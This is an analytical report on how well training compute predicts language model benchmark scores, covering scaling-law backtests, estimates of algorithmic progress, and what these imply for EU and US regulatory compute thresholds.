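Training compute should predict test scores best within a family of models that one developer trained in much the same way. Ruan and colleagues list estimated training compute and test scores for Alibaba's seven Qwen1.5 models. One of the tests is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general and professional knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. A straight line fitted to the five smallest models' MMLU scores against log(compute) rises by 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. It predicts 75.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 74.3%, and 79.2% for the 72-billion-parameter model, which scored 77.2%.

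These errors of one or two points are small, but the larger model used less than four times as much compute as the largest model used to fit the line. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested a longer extrapolation and found larger errors. It used checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) from the first 80,000 training steps to predict scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The root mean square error (RMSE), an average that gives large misses extra weight, was 5.5 points for forecasts from compute and 5.9 for forecasts from loss.

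One of the tests was HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Every curve fit the early checkpoints with an R² above 0.9, but the forecast from loss was 9 points too high. The forecast from a measure built on expert solutions to the task was off by only 0.3 points, and across all the tests this measure cut the average error to 2.4 points. Training compute contains no information about which task comes next, so a developer with such task-specific measures can forecast better than a regulator who knows only the number of FLOP.

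Open-ended problems need a different kind of score, because the model has to write an answer. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and fitted

−log(pass-at-k) = E + B / C^α

with separate values of E, B and α for each k. They tested it on Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They backtested the curve by predicting the result of the most expensive run, at 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP, first from the cheapest checkpoints alone and then with progressively more expensive ones included.

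On 128 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the forecasts became useful only once the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target model's compute. The relative error then levelled off at around 10% for both 1 and 100 attempts. This error is in −log(pass-at-k), so a forecast for a true success rate of 5% could be anywhere from about 3.7% to 6.7%. With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models within about 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the errors stayed larger. When the fit included only smaller models, its coefficients were unstable.

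By this standard, a forecast for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need a comparable model trained with at least 10^24 FLOP. The rule comes from one small model family, whose largest run used less than 1/400 of the European compute threshold, so the range over which forecasts hold could be shorter or longer for frontier models. Outsiders would struggle to test this because Pythia was the only public family the researchers knew of with enough checkpoints over a wide enough range of compute. They rejected newer families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3 for lack of usable checkpoints or token counts.

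They also tried a curve with separate terms for parameters and tokens, like the Chinchilla law. It fit the whole range of models more closely than the curve based on compute alone, but overall it was no better at predicting the model trained with the most compute. Regulators who ask developers for parameter and token counts as well as total FLOP might gain little forecasting accuracy, at least within a single model family.

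Predicting loss first, and then the score from the loss, doesn't always help either. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and others and found a smooth, predictable relation between loss and score in 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. The researchers classified existing results and did not test forecasts, and another formula might still predict curves that are not close to their simple form. Still, anyone who chose one of these tasks to forecast before seeing the data would have been more likely to pick an irregular one.

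The text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on text from the C4 collection, models trained on the RedPajama collection improved sooner on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, than models trained on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both studied, and three showed clearly different trends in the two groups' set-ups. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one group's scores followed a clean scaling law, while the other's rose and fell.

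*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a much more regular relationship. All its models fell on a single curve of average score on five tasks against loss, whatever their size and whichever method was used to stretch the training data. This is compatible with the irregular results Lourie and colleagues found, because the curve averages over tasks in one controlled set-up, while they looked at individual tasks and changed the set-up.

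### Forecasts across developers

The Qwen1.5 line is much less accurate for other developers' models. For Falcon-180B, it predicts an MMLU score of 87.5%, which is 18 points too high. For BLOOM, an older multilingual model, it predicts 69.7%, but the model scored 30.9%. Its prediction for Google's Gemma-7B, however, is 66.4%, close to the actual score of 66.0%. An official who knew only the models' training compute could not tell which of these predictions to trust.

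In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) studied the problem on a much larger scale, using 56,143 results from 51 models in six families on BIG-bench, a collection of tests written by many researchers. They trained several statistical models to predict a score from the language model's family and number of parameters, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The number of parameters is a rougher measure of scale than compute because it leaves out the amount of training data.

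With a random split, their best predictor had an R² above 95% and an RMSE of 5 points. When they held out every result for certain combinations of model families and tasks, its R² fell to 86% and its RMSE rose to 8.4 points. A predictor based on decision trees did just as well on the random split, but its R² fell to 77% on the harder test. Even in the harder test, the predictors had the new family's results on other tasks, which a regulator wouldn't have before testing the model.

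Predicting the scores of larger models was far harder. When Ye and colleagues held out the largest GPT-3 model, R² was 0.70 and the error was 13 points. When they held out Google's largest PaLM model, R² was 0.15 and the error was 27 points. R² rose to 0.68 when they trained the predictor on a tenth of the PaLM model's results.

The study also separated the tasks that other researchers had called emergent. On the random split, R² was 0.94 for these tasks and 0.95 for the rest. This small gap is weak evidence that emergence is easy to predict, because the predictor had usually seen a similar jump in another model or in the same model with a different prompt. In tests where it had seen no results for a model family on a task, it also predicted jumps that did not happen, so a regulator who relied on it would have had false alarms as well as missed warnings.

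Other studies use curves that anyone can write down. Scores have a floor and a ceiling, so David Owen, in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), fitted S-curves of this kind:

log(s / (1 − s)) = α + β × log(C)

where s is the score on a scale from 0 to 1. He pooled public models from different families and extrapolated across an order of magnitude of compute. Average scores over many tasks turned out to be much easier to predict than scores on single tasks, which fits the case for averaging.

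According to Ruan and colleagues, compute predicts scores less accurately when model families are pooled because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of compute. They collected 77 models from 21 families and combined eight benchmarks into a few general measures of ability, the first of which accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Within a family, this measure rose almost linearly with log(compute), with R² above 0.9, but the line differed between families.

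They then tried to predict harder tasks, including four that earlier researchers had called emergent. By default, they fit their predictions to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Meta's Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and tested them on the other 30. Predictions from training compute were poor, but those from the general measures of ability were much better, even when the models used for the fit scored only slightly above chance.

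"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" presented its formulas in May 2024, and the researchers committed to checking the predictions four months later. By September they had 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the European threshold. The formulas extrapolated well to the new models on the emergent tasks. On school maths problems, the forecasts for plain prompting were somewhat off but still better than those based on compute. This is one of the few forecasts that researchers fixed before the results existed, but it is evidence for predicting one test score from others rather than from compute. A forecaster has to run the easier tests on each new model first, so the method can't replace a threshold that applies before training.

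Ruan and colleagues compare models from different developers by converting each model's measured ability into the amount of compute that a Llama-2 model would have needed to match it. A regulator could compare that figure with a compute threshold, but would then be relying on capability tests.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask a question that suits compute better. They estimate how well the best models do with a given amount of pre-training compute once developers have finished improving them. For each benchmark they fit a curve that 98% of models should fall on or below:

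q(z) = y₀ + H × σ(a + bz)

Here z is log(compute), y₀ is the curve's lower limit, H is its height, and σ is the logistic S-curve. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve reaches 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

To test the curves, Zhang and colleagues sorted thousands of open models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted each curve to the models from one period and checked it against those from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, at most about 4% of the new models beat the curve, compared with the intended 2%. On a set of hard maths problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more of the new models than intended beat the earliest curve.

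Much of this stability might come from the high bar rather than from compute, so the S-curve needs to be compared with a forecast that ignores compute. Predicting a single score for models of every size missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average across the benchmarks, against 2.2 points for the S-curve. The S-curve also did about 21% better on a measure that penalises forecasts for being too high as well as too low. Including compute clearly improves the forecast, although by less than a chart of rising curves might suggest. The test covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it shows that the curves can last a few months, but not that they extend to larger training runs.

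Zhang and colleagues later evaluated another 2,400 open models, released up to March 2026. The curves still lay above the best new results on most benchmarks. Hard maths was again the main exception, and the best scores there rose mainly among models with large amounts of compute. For closed frontier models, the researchers fitted the science questions with both the S-curve and a more flexible curve and got similar results. That supports the S-shape at the frontier, but it doesn't test a forecast, because both curves were fitted to the same scores.

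Their results also suggest that compute predicts the best score developers can get from a model through further training better than it predicts the model's score straight after pre-training. Among models that had only been pre-trained, those with more compute often scored lower than smaller ones. The upper limit after further training rose much more consistently with compute. A regulator concerned with the most a model might do could reasonably prefer the upper limit, but it is set so that two in every hundred models score above it, and those may be the models that matter to the regulator.

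### How far apart models with equal compute can be

The pairs below compare base models, which developers had not yet tuned to follow instructions, using data from the appendix to the study by Ruan and colleagues. The models in each pair had almost the same training compute but very different scores. HumanEval consists of short programming problems.

| Training compute | Models | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
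|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP | Phi-2 / Pythia-12B | 58% / 26% | 75% / 70% | 49% / 12% |
| 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP | Qwen1.5-4B / GPT-NeoX-20B | 57% / 25% | 72% / 73% | 26% / 13% |
| 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | Yi-6B / CodeLlama-7B | 64% / 31% | 77% / 61% | 16% / 34% |
| 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Qwen-72B / CodeLlama-70B | 77% / 60% | 86% / 78% | 37% / 55% |

These pairs are extreme cases, chosen for their contrast. MMLU scores vary less among the four base models in the appendix with between 2.4 × 10^23 and 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, from 57% to 68%. But a law applies to extreme cases too, and the third pair is almost exactly at the threshold the European Commission uses to indicate a general-purpose model.

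The gaps have several causes. Phi-2's developers trained it partly on text that other models had written, and the estimate leaves out the compute used to generate that text. The Commission's wider count could include some of it. Meta trained the CodeLlama models further on computer code, and they beat the models they were paired with at programming but fell well behind on general knowledge. GPT-NeoX-20B came out about two years before Qwen1.5-4B, and training methods improved in between. GPT-NeoX-20B scores no better than guessing on MMLU but slightly beats the newer model on HellaSwag, so even their ranking depends on the test.

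We can convert a gap in scores into an equivalent difference in compute. Between the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, MMLU scores rose by 26 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the 31.5-point gap in the second pair corresponds to about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. At the Qwen1.5 rate of 18 points per tenfold increase, it corresponds to a factor of more than 50. Both factors exceed the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds. In the most direct comparison, Falcon-180B and Qwen1.5-14B both scored about 69.5%, although Falcon-180B was trained with 11 times as much compute.

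These errors matter for a threshold because they can put models near the line on the wrong side of it. Suppose a regulator in early 2024 had wanted to examine every base model that scored at least 70% on MMLU, and had set a cut-off of 10^24 FLOP to find them. Five base models with known compute in the appendix reached that score. The cut-off would have caught three of them and missed Yi-34B and Qwen1.5-32B. It would also have caught two models that scored below 70%, one of them by less than half a point.

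Lowering the cut-off to 6 × 10^23 FLOP would have caught all five models, but with four unnecessary examinations instead of two. That is a good result for a first filter, but the cut-off was chosen after seeing the scores. A regulator who had to choose it beforehand could have used the Qwen1.5 line, which reaches 70% at about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or the two Llama-2 models, which imply a cut-off of about 8.5 × 10^23. The first would have caught all five models, and the second would have missed the same two as the original cut-off.

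## How the compute needed for a given capability changes

A compute threshold that sorts one year's models correctly can miss equally capable models a year later, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b (2025) with about as much compute as GPT-3 (2020), but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU. A line fitted to GPT-3 and its contemporaries would have predicted a much lower score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this comparison to estimate that the compute needed for a given MMLU score fell by a factor of two to five each year. Researchers usually call this decline algorithmic progress, although better training data may account for much of it.

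### Separating compute from better methods

To measure the change, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simple model:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Capability here is a single score that they estimate for each AI model from its results on many benchmarks. The slope k describes how much a model gains from extra compute when its developer changes nothing else. The term b stands for the quality of the methods and data, and it rises over time. If b rises by Δb in a year, k × ln(compute) can fall by the same amount without any loss of capability. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

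g = exp(Δb / k)

The slope k is hard to estimate because compute and methods have improved together, so Ho and colleagues estimate it within families of models that share the same algorithms and data. Only three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, had enough public data, with four models each. Their slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. At the average of 0.168, a tenfold increase in compute raises capability by about 0.39 units, less than the 0.49 units between GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4.5.

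Ho and colleagues hold k fixed and calculate b for the models at the capability frontier, excluding distilled models. They find that b rose by 0.297 a year, so g = exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6. A year of better methods therefore raised capability about as much as a sixfold increase in compute.

Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in it change g a lot. The estimate of g for the whole industry depends on twelve models from one company. The LLaMA 2 slope gives a g of 4, with a 95% interval from 1 to 10. The LLaMA 3.1 slope gives 20, with an interval from 7 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range is 1 (no improvement) to 50.

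Other methods give different answers from much the same data, and an analyst could have defended reporting a g of either 3 or 20. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all the models with known compute, they got a steeper slope of 0.22 and a g of 2.7 or 3.5, depending on which record-setting models they followed. That slope is probably too steep, because newer models tend to have more compute as well as better methods, and the regression counts some of the gains from methods as gains from compute. A regression on both compute and release date gave a g of 20. Searching directly for later models that reached a similar capability with less compute gave values from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

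### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and others published the best-known earlier estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 6.3. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data widened the interval for g to between 1.5 and 64.

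Scher (2025) of MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of several score levels, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average of the lines, which Scher rounds to 60. After also considering earlier studies, Scher expects a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

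The 2024 study covered only pre-training and stopped in 2023, before developers found new ways to improve models after pre-training. Scher's data run from 2023 to 2025 and include those improvements. Scher also measures catch-up, which is how quickly followers reach a level of capability that another developer has already reached. Catch-up may be faster than the rate at which better methods improve the best models, because followers can train on a leader's output and know that the goal is achievable. Catch-up is the more relevant rate for a legal threshold, since the threshold fails when a model below it matches the capability of an earlier model that was well above it.

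Scher's method is also more exposed to errors in the data. It always picks the model with the lowest compute, so one estimate that is far too low can determine the whole line. An early version gave about 200 times a year because a few compute figures were wrong. In the corrected results, one score level has a g of 2 and another has 30,000. The second figure is implausible as a yearly rate of improvement in training methods. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute.

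A commenter on the post suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which used unusually large amounts of compute, were responsible for the result. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the claim, but the drop in the average suggests that the median is more reliable.

After a long argument about method, Scher and the commenter made forecasts that others can check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The commenter predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with a narrower interval. Scher's forecast implied a g of 20, and the commenter's implied about 13. Scoring the forecasts requires the 2025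 version of the index, and Scher expected its mix of tests to change.

In a more recent post, Epoch AI estimated g at around 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, counting improvements after pre-training. Epoch AI also described a weakness in the 2024 study, its assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

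Two other figures are close to the 2024 estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test has fallen by a factor of 3.2 a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. But the price of using a model is different from the compute needed to train it, so this agreement adds only a little confidence.

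Some measured progress may come from the growth of compute itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older one. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. On a log scale, 88% of the total gain came from the move to transformers and the Chinchilla division of compute between parameters and data, both of which help more as compute grows.

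Suppose nobody invents anything for a year, but the largest training run becomes four times as big. The largest model now gains more from the transformer than last year's did, and a method that assumes equal gains at every size may count the difference as algorithmic progress. A model that stays at 10^24 FLOP gets no such gain. If much of the measured progress is of this kind, the capability that corresponds to a fixed compute threshold changes more slowly than the headline estimates imply. The evidence is thin, however, because the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP and the total gain is an extrapolation to 10^23. The explanation also doesn't fit the past few years well, since capability has risen quickly without much growth in the best models' training compute.

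### How long a fixed threshold keeps its meaning

If g stays constant, a later model can match an earlier one that used R times as much compute after

t = ln(R) / ln(g) years

The table applies this to the tenfold difference between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly factor g | Source of the figure | Time until a 10^24 model matches an earlier 10^25 model | Compute that matches the 10^25 model after two years |
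|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottom of the range in Ho and colleagues | Never | 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 | Roughly the 2024 study | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 | Central estimate in Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10 | Epoch AI's later best guess | 1 year | 10^23 FLOP |
| 16 | Scher's median | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 50 | Top of the range in Ho and colleagues | 7 months | 4 × 10^21 FLOP |

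It is hard to believe that the rate in the bottom row could last for years. At that rate, two years after a 10^25 FLOP model appeared, a developer could match it with less than a fifth of the compute used for the largest model in Pythia, a family of small models. The compute needed may fall very quickly for a few months after a leading developer reaches a new level of capability, and then more slowly.

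Scher's results for GPT-4 suggest a more plausible long-run rate. GPT-4 scored 21.5 and was the first model in the data to pass 20. Over the next 28 months, the least compute needed to pass 20 fell by a factor of about 8.6 a year. At that rate, it falls tenfold in 13 months. This rate is probably the most useful single figure for the European threshold, because GPT-4 was one of the few models thought to be above the threshold when the Act was new.

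By late 2025 the 10^25 FLOP threshold no longer separated models like GPT-4 from weaker ones. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored three times as high as GPT-4 on the index with less than half the threshold amount of compute. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that two other Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, each used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training. The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat favors the newer models, because the index includes skills such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained for in 2023. The compute estimates also generally leave out work after pre-training. The European Commission counts that work and any private synthetic data, but together they would have to add more than one and a half times the estimated compute to put DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp over the threshold.

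*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that a regulator worried about a fixed level of danger has to keep lowering the threshold, but that this stops helping once a dangerous model needs so little compute that someone can train it on a small, unmonitored cluster. Running such models is already easy. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the public can probably use a new frontier capability without restrictions within a year of its first appearance.

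### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 is the better model, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute. Every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall, because it ran more experiments, but the EU's compute count leaves out failed experiments.

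On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scores 2.65. With the average slope of 0.168, the gap of 0.56 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is equivalent to a 28-fold increase in compute. The equivalent increase is about 16-fold with the LLaMA 2 slope and about 100-fold with the LLaMA 3.1 slope. At a g of 6, half a year of steady progress would have been equivalent to only a 2.4-fold increase.

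The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 looks quite different. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow reports that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4 and scored at least as well as a trend fitted to Llama 3 models would predict. The extra compute accounts for 0.39 of the 0.49 units gained, which leaves 0.10 for almost two years of better methods, or a g of about 1.4.

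From GPT-4 to GPT-5, capability rose by 1.05 units. Compute explains at most 0.39 of that, because GPT-5 used less than ten times GPT-4's compute. The remaining 0.66 units or more, spread over 2.4 years, imply that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor (g) of at least 5 a year. The central estimate of 6 is about right as an average across the three models but badly wrong for each of the two steps between them. A regulator who had divided a compute threshold by six every year would have lowered it too fast until early 2025 and then fallen far behind within months.

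Most of the jump came from reinforcement learning after pre-training. The model attempts problems, such as maths questions, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to right answers. The resulting reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. From around September 2024, tripling the compute for later training could improve a model at least as much as tripling the compute for pre-training.

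In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a developer once had to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to reach a certain performance. With the new methods, the developer would need $20 million for pre-training and the same $2 million for post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

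A change like this at first adds little to the compute counted toward a threshold. Tripling the $2 million spent on post-training adds only 2% to the $202 million total, even if it improves capability as much as another $400 million of pre-training would. The same proportional increase adds more to the total as post-training grows. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute is rising tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and tripling it again would then double the total. The Commission's count would include that increase, but a count limited to pre-training, which Heim and Koessler preferred in 2024, would not.

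For this reason Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. A shortage of chips also held back the largest runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Josh You of Epoch AI did not expect a new run of that size until 2027.

GPT-5 may have been trained with less compute than the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although GPT-4.5, with ten times the compute of GPT-4, was probably above it. Ho and colleagues say that GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, and Transformer reports estimates of between about 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP for xAI's largest run. If that run produced Grok 4, GPT-5 used between about 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but could be on either side of the American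 one.

### Distillation and compute spent on answers

A distilled model's training compute can leave out most of the compute behind its abilities. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, the language model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, distilling a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would take only 3 × 10^23 FLOP. It is quite uncertain whether a general-purpose model could be distilled this well, since DistilBERT was small and had a narrow range of uses.

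Distillation can copy existing capability using little compute, but it produces new capability less readily. Somebody has to train the larger model first, and that model will often be above the threshold, so the authorities may already know what the copy can do. But the copy may belong to another company or be free for anyone to download, and safeguards on the original don't automatically carry over. Developers may also use distillation to train frontier models. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 partly on output from GPT-4.5.

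A model's score also depends on how much compute it uses when answering. In the 2025 data from Artificial Analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 with extended reasoning and 41 without it. None of the compute thresholds reviewed in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) accounts for this inference compute.

Developers can trade training compute for inference compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute reduces inference compute about tenfold. Scher describes a case in the opposite direction. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about a tenth of the compute of its earlier Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model overtook the older one within 7.5 months of the older one's release. But the newer model cost more to run on the tests because it wrote far more text for each answer. Some of the apparent algorithmic progress in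 training therefore comes from shifting compute to inference.

Whether the cost of running a model protects anyone depends on the task. Scher thinks it matters little for catastrophic misuse, and cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The commenter who challenged Scher's figures replied that the cost does matter for the most advanced economically useful work. Both could be right, but a regulator concerned with serious attacks should probably plan for attackers who can afford to run a model for a long time.

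### Whether the ranking by compute survives

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the best models still come from the developers with the most compute, even if 10^25 FLOP means less each year. A regulator could then keep ranking models by compute and raise the threshold as the largest training run grows. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports this argument for the frontier. Over the period it covers, frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. But it also found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for a given capability, and that the compute needed to reach modest capability levels fell by up to 8,000-fold. Compute is therefore a poor guide to which developers can reach a level that others have already passed.

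Three models from 2025 show how loosely training compute matches capability near the top of the ranking. Grok 4 probably used the most compute, followed by GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5. On the capability scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scores 2.65, Grok 4 scores 2.51 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. Ranking the models by compute therefore puts only one of the three pairs in the right order, Grok 4 above GPT-4.5.

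In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164 on its capability index. Astra also set a record in mathematics, but Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Whichever model used more compute, ranking the two by compute would give the wrong order for either mathematics or software engineering.

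Such mistakes matter little for a first filter as long as both models are above the threshold. The gap in compute between the best models and the largest ones is a bigger problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, the largest run would have reached 56 times GPT-4's compute by September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4. Epoch AI found that month that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. A threshold set at a tenth of the projected largest run would have missed most of them.

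DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is a harder case for the ranking. In July 2025, Grok 4 became the first model in Scher's data to score at least 65, and DeepSeek's model reached the same level less than three months later. If Grok 4 used between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, DeepSeek's model used between 26 and 260 times less. To cover both models, a threshold would have had to be below 4% of Grok 4's compute, and possibly below 0.4%.

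## Extrapolating capability trends over time

A forecaster can predict capability from release dates instead of training compute by plotting the best score at each date, fitting a line and extending it. The date stands in for everything that improves over time, including compute, training methods and data, so the forecaster doesn't need the figures that companies keep secret. The forecast holds only while the combined pace of these improvements stays the same.

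Companies and regulators need such forecasts for capability thresholds, and for judging how long any rule will last. If a measure of capability stands at h today and doubles every d months, it reaches a threshold H after

t = d × log₂(H / h) months

Suppose the threshold H is 16 times today's measured capability h, or four doublings away. The threshold is 28 months away if the doubling time d is seven months, and 16 months away if d is four months. An error in d shifts the predicted date more when the threshold is further away, while an error in h shifts it by the same amount at any distance. If today's capability is twice the measured value, the threshold arrives one doubling time earlier than predicted.

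### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because the best models soon score close to 100%. To get a longer series, Ho and colleagues put the results of many benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model's predicted score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic S-curve. The slope is steep if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 3 (invented values), GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, should score about 18%, GPT-4.5, at 2.09, about 49%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, about 84%.

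C, D and α are not known beforehand, so the fit has to estimate them together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. An algorithm finds the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

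The formula does not set a unique scale, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add 1 to every C and D, or if you double every C and D and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, where one of these units equals about 22 points.

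The fit doesn't use dates or compute, so the nearly linear rise in the best models' capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption. A drawback of the method is that it reduces each model to a single number. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores is 0.81, measured on the same data used for the fit. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, because hardly any model has scored well on them yet.

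### The index before and after 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the capabilities of record-setting models up to the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The models of that year were slightly more capable than the line predicted. All the record-setters after the cut-off were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. Ho and colleagues chose the date as a hard case because the first reasoning models came out that month. The backtest covers only this one date, so it doesn't give an average forecast error.

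They also fitted two joined lines to the whole series and estimated from the data that the lines met in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that break and by 0.689 after it. A forecaster who knew the correct level in September 2024 but used the earlier slope would have been 0.34 units too low a year later, or about six months of progress at the new pace.

An error of 0.34 units looks small on the index, but it grows when someone converts it into the length of task a model can complete. Ho and colleagues relate the two by

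time horizon in minutes ≈ exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

so a capability estimate that is 0.34 units too low gives a time horizon that is too short by a factor of 3.5. The conversion itself is rough. Its R² is 0.85, and Ho and colleagues validated it on a random 40% of the models, a split that can leave close relatives of the same model on both sides. A company whose policy sets a limit in hours of work would still feel the difference between a slight error and a 3.5-fold one.

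April 2024 is surprisingly early for the break, because the reasoning models that probably caused it arrived five months later. The method for finding breaks is also prone to false positives. It fits the two lines, divides the later slope by the earlier one and reports an acceleration if the ratio reaches a set level, here 2. On synthetic data with a real doubling of pace and moderate noise, it detected the acceleration within two or three months. On synthetic data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

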